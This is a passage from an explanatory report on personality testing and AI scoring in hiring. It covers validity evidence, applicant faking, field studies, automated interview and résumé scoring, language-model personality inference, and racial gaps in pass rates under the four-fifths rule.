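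Michael Campion, another of the editors, collected the meta-analyses of both kinds of test. The median validity was 0.10 for personality and 0.20 for ability before corrections, and 0.18 and 0.40 after them. Kevin Murphy had heard Barrick estimate that all five traits together, with the most generous corrections, explained about 15% of the variation in performance. Murphy thought even that was too high, and compared it with 20 to 25% for ability. That range rests on the old validity estimate of 0.51. With the revised estimate of 0.31, ability explains about 10%.

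Schmitt was also sceptical about integrity tests, which rank level with ability tests in the revised table. Many of the studies behind them asked people on the test whether they had stolen, then used admissions of theft as the outcome to be predicted. The resulting correlation mostly shows that people answer similar questions consistently. In seven studies that tested applicants and measured the outcome some other way, the average validity was 0.09 before correction. Murphy thought integrity tests were more valid than Schmitt believed, but could not say what they measured.

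Two groups of researchers published replies, and Morgeson and colleagues answered both in *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (2007). One group, Ones, Dilchert, Viswesvaran and Judge, argued that employers should look at the traits in combination and at outcomes beyond job performance, such as leadership and career satisfaction. Morgeson and colleagues responded with figures showing that the other four traits added almost nothing to conscientiousness in predicting job performance. All five traits together had a corrected correlation of 0.23 with overall performance, the same as conscientiousness alone. With objective measures of performance, the correlations were 0.20 for all five and 0.19 for conscientiousness.

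The other reply, by Tett and Christiansen, is harder to dismiss. They argued that averages hide useful results because the same trait can help in one job and hurt in another. If agreeableness correlates 0.20 with performance among care workers and -0.20 among debt collectors, the average is zero, even though a test of agreeableness would help predict performance in both jobs. Their remedy is to analyse the job and choose the traits that matter for it. Morgeson and colleagues called this intriguing, but wanted researchers to predict the direction of each correlation before seeing the data. Otherwise, chance results in either direction would count as successes, and a worthless test would appear to have some validity.

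Neither side disputed the raw averages. The defence applies to an employer that has worked out which traits its job needs and checked that they predict performance there. It gives little support to a standard questionnaire that an employer buys and uses for every vacancy. Campion accepted that a personality test can add a little to a cognitive ability test, because the two scores barely overlap, as long as it does not replace the ability test or get too much weight. An employer that rejects applicants early on a personality score alone gives that score all the weight.

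### When more of a trait stops helping

So far the assumption has been that a higher score is better, or lower in the case of neuroticism. Some employers instead compare applicants with an "ideal profile", which is a target level for each trait, perhaps taken from the averages of their best staff. The fit score then depends on the distance from the target:

distance = √[(score 1 − target 1)² + (score 2 − target 2)² + …]

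Suppose the targets are 70 for conscientiousness, 50 for agreeableness and 60 for extraversion. An applicant who scores 95, 50 and 60 is 25 points away from the targets. Another who scores 60, 55 and 55 is about 12 points away and ranks higher, despite scoring 35 points lower on conscientiousness. The formula penalizes a score above the target as much as one equally far below it.

In-Sue Oh, one of the critics of the revised ability estimates, and colleagues studied whether the relationship between personality traits and job performance is curved. They used machine-learning models that can fit curves and then show which traits contribute most to the prediction. Temple University's *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations* reports that conscientiousness was the strongest predictor, but its benefit levelled off, and people with extremely high scores did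 no better than those somewhat below them. Agreeableness also had a slightly curved relationship with performance.

If performance levels off at a score of 85 rather than declining, an applicant who scores 95 should do about as well as one who scores 85. A levelling-off therefore doesn't support an ideal profile that marks down the higher scorer, or strict ranking by score near the top. A low cutoff fits the evidence better, because it separates people only in the range where the score makes a difference.

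The curves were also slight. Models that allowed for them predicted performance only a little better than straight-line models, and mostly when they used narrower traits within the Big Five. Which narrower traits mattered depended on the job, even between different kinds of sales work. Pletzer and Abrahams argue that being orderly matters most where the job leaves people room to be disorderly, so the same score can matter more in one workplace than in another.

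### Why applicants score differently

Applicants can claim to be organised on a personality questionnaire even if they aren't, whereas they can't fake skill at arithmetic on a numerical test. For the 2007 critique, Campion reviewed 112 articles on faking that had appeared by May 2002. Almost all of the 39 studies that tested whether people can raise their scores when they try found that they can. Real applicants don't exaggerate as much as they could. Of 14 studies of applicants' scores, seven found that applicants scored higher than other people, four found less distortion than expected and three found similar scores.

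More recent estimates of the increase in scores are moderate. *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), an article by the test developer ITB Academic Tests, puts it at 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion. Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) summarise a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people with and without something at stake. When something was at stake, scores were moderately higher on average and slightly less spread out.

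An increase of 0.59 standard deviations changes what a percentile means. If the publisher compares applicants with working adults who had nothing at stake, the typical applicant will appear more conscientious than about 72% of them. If the publisher compares applicants with each other, someone of average conscientiousness who answers frankly will score higher than only about 28% of the others, and a cutoff at the 30th percentile would reject that person.

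Lying explains only part of the increase, and Robert Dipboye, who was on the 2004 panel, suspected that part is small. Some people have an inflated view of themselves. Others describe the person they hope to become, as when someone who has never managed anyone agrees with "I am a leader". Dipboye's students also found many of the standard statements confusing. They wanted to know which "things" were meant in "I worry about things", and how often "seldom" was.

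Personality questionnaires measure something different when people are applying for a job. In a 1993 study by Schmit and Ryan, the five traits were almost unrelated among students, with an average correlation of 0.01. Among applicants, the average correlation between the dimensions was 0.34, and the largest dimension combined statements from four different traits that all described an ideal applicant. A high conscientiousness score in that group therefore partly reflects how well the person understood what the employer wanted to hear.

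Some applicants exaggerate more than others, which changes their ranking and can change who is hired. The effect is worst when an employer hires only a few of the top scorers. Suppose that 100 people apply for five jobs and four of them exaggerate wildly. The correlation between score and performance across all 100 will hardly change, but those four may get most of the jobs. Studies in the 1990s found that exaggeration changed who was hired but left this correlation similar.

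Evidence on whether faking affects validity was split for a long time. In Campion's review, eight studies found an effect and ten found none. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) have since pooled a much larger set of results in *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*. Two of these researchers, Tett and Christiansen, had defended personality tests in 2007.

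| | Low stakes (such as testing current staff) | High stakes (such as testing applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched samples | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Matched samples | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The unmatched comparison, of 8,883 people in low-stakes settings and 68,372 in high-stakes ones, shows a modest gap in validity, which might come from differences in the jobs or the questionnaires. When Loy and colleagues compared matched samples, validity in low-stakes settings was more than double that in high-stakes ones. In the pool of 100 applicants, about 24 of the 40 who pass would be good workers at a validity of 0.27, and about 22 at 0.12, which is two more than expected by chance. Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat evidence from current staff as provisional until they have data from applicants.

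That advice affects most of the figures above. Of the 113 samples that Kepes and McDaniel analysed, 109 were of incumbents. The four samples of applicants had a higher average, 0.24 against 0.16, the opposite of what Loy and colleagues found. But Kepes and McDaniel thought four samples were too few for firm conclusions.

*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (Fine, 2025) appears to offer stronger contrary evidence. It compared how well the same test predicted the same criterion among incumbents and applicants at two large financial institutions, with 2,942 and 2,880 people. Applicants showed signs of managing their image, yet validity did not differ significantly between the groups. Correcting the incumbents' figures for range restriction would probably have made them too high, which favours Sackett's side in the dispute about corrections.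 But Fine describes the people as consumers, so it is likely that the incumbents were existing customers, that the applicants were applying to become customers, and that the criterion was not work performance. The study shows that exaggeration need not reduce a test's validity, but it is weak evidence about hiring.

One theory is that exaggeration can help prediction, because a person who works out what an interviewer or a commanding officer wants, and presents that side of themselves, may do the same on the job. *Strategic Selves* (2026), a large study of military selection, is based on this idea. It may apply to jobs such as sales, where managing an impression is part of the work, but it is less convincing for a night-shift technician. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, concluded from the meta-analyses that validity does decline.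 For an ordinary employer screening applicants, a validity of 0.12 or 0.13 is more realistic than 0.27.

Chatbots could make faking worse. An applicant who takes the test at home can paste in the job advert and the statements and ask which answers the employer would prefer. This adds little on an ordinary rating scale, since most people can guess the preferred answers. It may matter more for forced-choice tests, which depend on the preferred answer being hard to see. Most research on faking predates the wide use of chatbots and measures what people do unaided, so it can't show how large the effect is.

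Attempts to catch or correct faking have a poor record. Campion's review covered 33 studies of detection, of which 12 reported some success, seven reported none, and the rest only proposed methods. Morgeson and colleagues concluded that adjusting scores for suspected faking does not improve validity, but saw some promise in bogus items, which might ask applicants how often they use a tool that does not exist. Loy and colleagues still recommend statistical corrections, along with forced-choice formats. Dipboye thought forced choice promising but expensive to develop and hard to keep secure. Dipboye suggested instead telling applicants what the test measures and letting them explain their answers, which would be slow with thousands of applicants.

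### What happened when firms adopted the tests

Economists have used personnel records from firms that gradually introduced a test to study what changes as a result, which correlations don't show. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, followed a US retail chain with 1,363 stores, each employing about 10 to 20 workers in ordinary shop jobs. Until June 1999, applicants filled in a short paper form and the store manager interviewed those who looked suitable. Over the following year, the chain installed computer kiosks where applicants took a 100-question personality test, which lasted about 20 minutes and covered conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion.

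Managers received each applicant's percentile and a colour, with red for the bottom quarter, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. They still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring red applicants, who made up fewer than 1% of hires. About one applicant in 11 got a job.

Because the stores got the kiosks at different times, Autor and Scarborough could compare stores that had the test with stores still waiting for it, while allowing for lasting differences between stores and for the season. The data covered 33,924 people, 8,363 of whom had taken the test. Before testing, half of the workers left within about 99 days. Those hired with the test stayed 22 days longer on average, a gain of about 12%. Stores had not been improving in the months before their kiosk arrived, which makes it less likely that the gain came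 from something else.

Black and Hispanic applicants scored on average 0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations lower than white applicants, but the racial mix of the people hired did not change. Tenure rose by 23 days for both Black and white workers. Autor and Scarborough infer that managers' informal judgements had already ranked the groups much as the test did.

Some of the gain in Autor and Scarborough's study may be due to other features of the kiosk and not to the personality scores, because the kiosk also asked applicants to consent to a criminal record check and gave managers suggested interview questions. Autor and Scarborough could not link individual workers' scores to how long they stayed. The vendor, Unicru, supplied the data and employed Scarborough, though the only condition its agreement with Autor's university put on the findings was that they be accurate.

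Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test when hiring for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. It combined personality questions with questions on reasoning, computer skills and imagined situations at work, so the results are not about personality alone. After allowing for differences between locations and over time, the study found that people hired after a location introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it.

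Managers could overrule the test. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green went unhired. They calculated the exception rate by dividing this total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that group of applicants. The average rate was 22%, and some managers made far more exceptions than others. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Their hires should have stayed longer if managers were overruling the test because they had noticed something it did not measure.

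Another possible explanation is that some managers had worse green applicants to choose from, or that their green applicants turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers, so they could not rule this out completely. They did compare applicants who were passed over one month and hired in a later one with the people hired ahead of them. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red applicant. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference too uncertain to rely on.

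This is one of the few direct comparisons between a score and a human recruiter, and the score did better. But the comparison measured how long people stayed, not how well they worked. This was a reasonable measure in both studies, because the employers were losing workers within months, and in the service firms the first weeks were paid training. Still, someone can stay for years and do the job badly, and a student who leaves after an excellent summer counts as a failure.

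Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, and testing had no clear effect on it. Green, yellow and red workers produced about the same amount, and managers who made more exceptions did not hire clearly more or less productive people. The test helped these firms find people who would stay, but there is no good evidence that it helped them find people who worked faster.

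Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, or where the manager works alongside the recruit. In the firms they studied, the people who hired workers generally did not supervise them afterwards.

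## Scores from games, recorded interviews and text

Applicants can usually tell which answers a personality questionnaire rewards. Games, recorded interviews and text analysis seem to avoid this problem because the software scores how people behave instead of how they describe themselves. Most of these scores come from a model trained on examples, though, so what they mean depends on those examples.

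### Two things a model can learn to copy

Some models copy trait ratings. The developer records several hundred people, asks human judges to rate each person's conscientiousness and other traits, and has a computer find the formula whose results come closest to the ratings:

predicted rating = (weight 1 × word count) + (weight 2 × loudness) + (weight 3 × share of long words) + …

The formula can then score people whom no judge has seen. The developer can also use people's own questionnaire answers as the target.

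Other models learn to recognise current staff. The pymetrics models do this by comparing current staff's gameplay with random profiles. The games measure qualities such as trust and planning, but the model scores applicants only on how closely they resemble current staff, with a cutoff of 0.5.

An invented example with a single feature shows what this rewards. Suppose that 80% of a company's warehouse staff react quickly in the games, compared with 50% of the random profiles. If the two sets of examples count equally in training, the score works out as:

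score = share of staff who play this way / (share of staff + share of random profiles)

A quick applicant gets 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50), or 0.62, and passes. A slow one gets 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or 0.29, and fails. A real model combines many features but works on the same principle. A score of 0.5 means that the applicant's way of playing is as common among the staff as among everyone else, not that the applicant has a 50% chance of doing the job well.

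The formula does not take into account whether quick staff work better than slow staff. Quick staff may be in the majority only because the company has tended to hire young people, in which case the model turns that habit into a requirement. The model can also miss a quality that matters. If half of the staff are patient, as in the general population, and the patient half do much better work, patience still scores 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50, the neutral value, and the model ignores it.

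Choosing better examples helps to some extent. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, a 2019 paper on automated hiring in the UK, describes pymetrics as training on the game results of top performers in each role. In the example, more of the top performers would be patient, so patience would start to raise a candidate's score. But because the model compares top performers with outsiders, whatever got them and their weaker colleagues hired would still raise scores too. To separate the traits linked to performance from those that got people hired, the developer would need to use the weaker colleagues as the negative examples.

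The pymetrics minimum of 50 incumbents is also a small group to learn from. If a model compared staff with outsiders on 200 features unrelated to the job, about 10 would differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Developers can limit this, but the proper check is whether the people recommended go on to do better work than those not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments, and the validation evidence it found for pymetrics was a "small case study".

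### Does it repeat, does it match, does it predict?

A score repeats if the same person gets about the same result on another day, which psychologists call test-retest reliability. It matches if it agrees with another measure of the same trait, such as a questionnaire or a judge's rating. It predicts if people with high scores later perform better at work. Vendors often present evidence for one of these as proof that their product "works", but a score can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, measurements of a person's height repeat almost perfectly but can't be used to judge conscientiousness.

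Poor repeatability, on the other hand, weakens everything else. If a trait correlates 0.30 with performance and the score has a reliability of 0.50, the score's correlation with performance will be about 0.30 × √0.50, or 0.21. Applicants also get more arbitrary results. Suppose that 100 people take an assessment twice and 40 pass each time. If scores follow a bell curve, this is how many of the 40 who passed the first time would pass again:

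| Test-retest correlation | Pass both times |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 24 |
| 0.72 | 28 |
| 0.90 | 33 |

A common textbook standard treats 0.90 as the minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals, and 0.95 as desirable.

### Personality from a recorded interview

The most thorough independent study of interview scoring is *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), which used 1,073 mock interviews from three groups. In the first, 324 online workers talked about topics such as their dream job. In the second, 432 students described times they had shown leadership or worked well in a team. In the third, 317 students answered questions written to bring out each of the Big Five traits. Research assistants or doctoral students watched every video and rated the person's traits, and most participants also rated themselves.

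Software then measured what people said, how they sounded and how their faces and heads moved. For each group and trait, Hickman and colleagues trained one model to predict the judges' ratings and another to predict the self-ratings, 30 models in all.

The models trained on judges' ratings matched those ratings fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.40 for people left out of the training and 0.37 for a different group who had answered different questions. The small drop matters because some vendors let employers write their own questions after training the model. Extraversion was the easiest trait to match, with a correlation of 0.64 across groups, which is better than one human judge's ratings would do. The models trained on self-ratings had correlations of only 0.12 within a group and 0.07 across groups.

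The gap arises partly because the judges rated participants differently from how the participants rated themselves. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.33 for extraversion and only 0.09 for conscientiousness. An interview shows how loudly someone talks, but it gives few clues about whether they finish what they start. The evidence on conscientiousness questionnaires therefore may not apply to a machine's conscientiousness score, because a model trained on judges' ratings reproduces impressions that are almost unrelated to the questionnaire answers.

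Hickman and colleagues tested whether the scores were consistent over time by having 99 more students answer the same interview questions twice, about 16 days apart on average. The table gives the average correlation between the two interviews. The "another model" columns correlate one model's scores from the first interview with scores from the second by a model trained on a different group, much as if an applicant had been interviewed through two vendors.

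| Trait | Trained on judges: same model | Trained on judges: another model | Trained on self-ratings: same model | Trained on self-ratings: another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.32 | -0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Emotional stability | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

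Questionnaire scores are much more stable than interview scores. Hickman and colleagues cite test-retest correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 for personality scales over six years. Some of the variation in interviews is natural, since people may tell a different story the second time, but an applicant could still be rejected because of the story they happened to choose.

Most of the features the models use are plausible. In all three groups, the conscientiousness models gave higher scores to people who said more and used words longer than six letters, and lower scores to people who used words like "yes" and "OK". The extraversion models gave higher scores to people who talked a lot, loudly and fast. Avoiding faked answers is one of the main reasons for scoring interviews automatically, but Hickman and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether applicants could learn to fake these scores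 too.

The study used the students' own reports of their grades and admissions test scores, and did not measure job performance. The machine's conscientiousness scores correlated between 0.09 and 0.21 with school grades. Hickman and colleagues say that vendors need evidence on performance and turnover before employers can justify using such scores to select people.

### Personality from a résumé or a profile

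Tools that infer personality from text need no interview. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) bought subscriptions to two of them, Humantic AI and Crystal, and tested whether their scores stayed the same. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they ran the résumés and LinkedIn profiles of 94 New York University graduate students through the tools, changing one thing at a time.

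Humantic AI and Crystal both report DiSC scores, which rate people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI calls the last one "calculativeness" and also reports the Big Five. The DiSC publisher states on its website that the scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of 80 to 100%, and Crystal 80%, but neither explained how it got its figure.

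The table shows the range of correlations across traits. A tool that ignored irrelevant details would have correlations close to 1 in at least the first three rows.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Same résumé scored about a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
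| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | -0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile scored 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

For two of the students, Crystal's steadiness score rose from about 30 to about 60 when the résumé was a PDF instead of plain text. For two others it roughly halved. Humantic AI's scores changed little with file format but depended heavily on whether the tool was reading a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. The table's figures for that comparison come from the 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. Some are negative, which means that students who ranked high on one document tended to rank low on the other. This matters because both tools let recruiters rank applicants scored from résumés against applicants scored from LinkedIn.

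People update their LinkedIn profiles, which may explain part of the change over several months. Rhea and colleagues also scored the résumés with the added LinkedIn address about four months after the plain ones, which may explain some of the difference between them. But they found a simpler reason for Humantic AI's odd results. When a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the software linked the two permanently and returned the same profile whenever it saw that email address again, even on an otherwise blank page. In one case it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of one of the student's references. Submitting a résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" changed the score for the linked LinkedIn profile.

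The sample was a small group of technical students, and both products may have changed since 2021. Rhea and colleagues did not measure job performance, but their conclusion does not depend on it, because if the choice of document changes the ranking, at least one of the rankings is wrong. Without job performance data, the study cannot show that the tools would be valid if the scores did repeat.

### HireVue's own evidence and the end of face scoring

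*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* found no validation information on HireVue's website in 2019. The company's researchers have since published some of the best evidence on whether any interview-scoring product predicts job performance. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues) tested a product that HireVue sells, and four of the paper's five authors worked for the company.

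They built models for 15 competencies, meaning job-related skills and habits such as adaptability, dependability and problem solving. Thirty trained judges rated real applicants' recorded answers against written descriptions of weak, middling and strong responses, with at least two judges for each answer. The models were trained to predict the average rating from a transcript. The models' scores correlated 0.66 on average with the judges' ratings, well above the 0.37 to 0.40 that Hickman and colleagues got for personality. Ratings of one answer against a written standard are easier for a model to reproduce than judgments of someone's whole character.

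Liff and colleagues measured repeatability using applicants who had taken an assessment of the same competency twice, about 44 days apart on average, and found a correlation of 0.72. This is clearly higher than the 0.50 that Hickman and colleagues found, but about 12 of the 40 people who pass in the pool of 100 would still fail on another attempt.

The 15 scores overlap a lot, with an average correlation of 0.58 between different competencies. The machine score for communication correlated more strongly with the other machine scores than with the judges' ratings of communication. Separate scores for teamwork, composure and initiative may largely be repeated measures of how well the person tells a story.

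Unlike the research above, the HireVue study measured performance. It covered 1,124 people at five US organisations, and the raw correlation between scores and performance averaged 0.24, ranging from 0.20 to 0.27. In one organisation, 259 call-centre workers recorded interviews, and the researchers compared their scores with customers' satisfaction ratings. In another, supervisors rated newly hired maintenance workers on a three-point scale after three months.

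The equivalent raw figure for structured interviews scored by people is 0.32, according to the 2022 re-examination of hiring methods by Sackett's team. HireVue's raw 0.24 is lower than that but higher than the 0.16 for cognitive ability tests in this century's studies. However, the HireVue figure is based on five studies and the interview figure on 105, and people did not score the same interviews for a direct comparison. A vendor with many clients also has some choice over which results to publish, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence than another study from the company.

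The HireVue models use only the transcript. Hickman and colleagues had included facial movement, but they avoided software that claims to detect emotions because a candidate who looks calm under pressure may not feel calm. By 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several US senators had questioned whether scoring interviews this way was legal. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

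Liff and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out the face and voice. Earlier research had found larger differences between demographic groups when models included nonverbal behaviour, and some facial software is less accurate for people with darker skin. Applicants may also dislike having their expressions scored. Leaving out the face and voice probably reduced accuracy only slightly for most traits. In the models that Hickman and colleagues trained on judges' ratings, movements of the face and head accounted for 9% of the weight for conscientiousness, and words accounted for over 80% for agreeableness, openness and emotional stability. But for extraversion, the face and head accounted for 28% and the voice for 38%.

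Software that no longer analyzes faces is still affected by how people speak, because it has to transcribe them correctly. Rhea and colleagues describe a test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, a co-author, in which phone interview software gave an "English competency" score to someone who had spoken only German or Chinese.

### Language models as judges

Building a scoring model used to take hundreds of rated interviews. A large language model can now read a transcript and return five trait scores on request, so almost any recruitment company can offer personality scoring. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) sets out the main options. A developer can ask the model for scores directly, ask it to reason step by step first, or train it further on interviews with known scores. The developer can also convert each transcript into a list of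 numbers and fit a regression, which is close to what Hickman and colleagues did.

Ease of use is not evidence of accuracy, and until recently most tests of accuracy were unrealistic. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that researchers relied largely on synthetic text or on labels from crowd workers. It compares personality scores from three models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek, with the interviewees' own results on a ten-question personality test.

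*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested models including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with simple and more complex prompts. When Mistral classified the writers of 2,467 essays by agreeableness, its results ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 on several measures. Always guessing the more common category would be right about 53% of the time, so these results are a poor basis for rejecting anyone.

Stronger models are now available and may read a transcript more perceptively, but they cannot find information that it lacks. In the study by Hickman and colleagues, even judges who watched the whole video had almost no idea how conscientious people considered themselves to be. A language model would face the same limit in predicting self-reports, though a weak match would not prove that its scores were useless for other purposes. Comparing its scores with personality scores also can't show whether the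 model predicts performance at work, which none of these three studies set out to measure.

Scores for competencies instead of traits may not measure each competency separately. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to 12 questions meant to bring out collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and a language model scored them on an 11-point scale. The scores were substantially correlated with one another, as HireVue's were. Someone who writes well may get a high leadership score without describing any leadership.

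### When an AI asks the questions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters judged the interview and the results of a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The AI conducted interviews but did not score anyone, though people often cite the experiment as proof that AI is better at hiring. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and the firm, PSG Global Solutions, had developed the AI agent itself.

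Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it after 30 days. The last two increases are about equal, so the extra recruits stayed about as often as the others. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. The later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

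Their explanation is that some human interviewers forget a question or let the conversation drift, which leaves the recruiter who makes the decision with less information. The AI asked more consistent questions while still responding to each person's answers, and its interviews collected more information relevant to hiring. If this explanation is right, some of the extra recruits were good applicants whom the firm would have rejected after a human-led interview.

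According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review them. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI. The experiment supports using AI to run a consistent interview for this kind of job, but it did not test having a model score the answers and apply a cutoff.

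### Training on performance itself

A developer can avoid the weaknesses of copying judges or incumbents by training the model on a record of who did well. This also takes data on people who did badly, and few employers have enough of it. In *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler tried this with loan officers at a microfinance lender, where qualifying for a bonus in the first year was a clear measure of performance.

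According to 190researchblog's summary of the results in *Improving AI Hiring*, the algorithm correctly predicted the outcome for 65.1% of employees it had not seen before, using only demographic data that the firm already held. Adding answers to survey questions about economic preferences raised that to 69.7%. The most useful questions were about willingness to take risks, patience, and how confident people were in their answers to a reasoning test. Economists usually measure such preferences by having people make choices with real money at stake, but plain survey questions worked as a substitute. These accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of employees earned the bonus. If 60% did, predicting a bonus for everyone would be right 60% of the time.

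Dargnies and colleagues then used the algorithm in a field experiment on new recruits. Some applicants seemed to present themselves strategically, for example by reporting lower neuroticism, but the algorithm still predicted who would earn a bonus. Its advantage over the managers' choices was small. People hired by the algorithm were significantly more likely to earn a bonus only when the comparison was limited to those still employed when the firm decided on bonuses. That restriction could make the algorithm look better than it was if more of its weaker recruits had already left.

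The experiment is unusual because it tested a score against human decision-makers, using real applicants and a measure of their work. But it covered one job at one lender, with an algorithm the researchers built for it. An algorithm trained on performance records also picks up any bias in them, as Hickman and colleagues warn about supervisors' ratings, though a bonus based on set targets may leave less room for bias.

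*AI Integration in Hiring*, a registered randomised experiment, is meant to collect performance reviews 3, 6 and 12 months after hiring, along with data on retention and output, and quarterly surveys of managers. Like the bonus data, these will cover only the people who were hired.

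## Racial and gender differences in who passes

Racial and gender differences in pass rates are easier to measure than how well a test predicts job performance, as long as applicants state their race and gender. Employers can count passes among everyone who takes the test, but they can measure job performance only among the people they hire.

The standard measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group that passes most often. If 50% of white applicants pass a test and 30% of Black applicants do, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. US regulators use the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Specialists call a substantially lower selection rate adverse impact, whatever its cause.

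### From average scores to pass rates

Psychologists express the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of 0.8 means that one group averages 8 points more than the other. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the gap and the cutoff together determine how many people pass:

share of the lower-scoring group that passes = Φ(z − gap)

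Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, and z is the point where Φ equals the higher-scoring group's pass rate. If half of that group passes, z is 0. If the other group's average score is 0.8 standard deviations lower, its pass rate is Φ(−0.8), or 21%, and the impact ratio is 0.21/0.50, or 0.42.

If the gap is 0.2 standard deviations and half of the higher-scoring group passes, 42% of the lower-scoring group passes, a ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer raises the cutoff until only 10% of the higher-scoring group passes, the lower-scoring group's pass rate drops to 6.9% (Φ(−1.28 − 0.2)). The ratio falls to 0.69, which fails the rule, although the applicants and the test are the same.

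| Gap in average scores | Impact ratio if 90% of the higher-scoring group pass | If 50% pass | If 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

When scores follow a bell curve, raising the cutoff shrinks the lower-scoring group's pass rate proportionally faster than the other group's, so the ratio between the two rates falls. A vendor therefore can't promise that a test is free of adverse impact without knowing where the employer will set the cutoff. If an employer simply took the top 100 scorers from 10,000 applicants, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would give a ratio of about 0.58.

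### The gaps on different kinds of test

In their work on the revised validity estimates, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues list the average score gap between white and Black test-takers for each hiring method. The last column of this table shows the result of the formula above for a cutoff that half of white applicants pass.

| Method | White–Black gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 | 0.43 |
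| Work sample | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Assessment centre | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Situational judgement test (knowledge type) | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Integrity test | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | −0.07 | 0.95 (for white applicants) |

The gap is largest on the ability test. The gaps on personality questionnaires are small, from 0.03 for agreeableness to 0.16 for extraversion, and Black test-takers score slightly higher on average on conscientiousness. At the retail chain Autor and Scarborough studied, Black applicants scored 0.19 lower than white applicants, slightly more than these averages suggest.

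Informal interviews also produce a gap, a larger one than structured interviews do. An employer that replaces its tests with managers' impressions would have less adverse impact than with an ability test, but probably more than with a personality questionnaire.

These figures are inexact. Bobko and Roth (2013) point out that a gap between two groups is mathematically a kind of correlation between scores and group membership, so the factors that distort validity coefficients distort it too. Range restriction, for example, makes the gap smaller among an employer's staff than among its applicants. The job knowledge figure comes from current employees, so the gap among applicants is probably wider.

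These averages do not show why the groups differ. Unequal schooling, test content more familiar to some groups and differences in who applies could all contribute.

### The trade-off between validity and diversity

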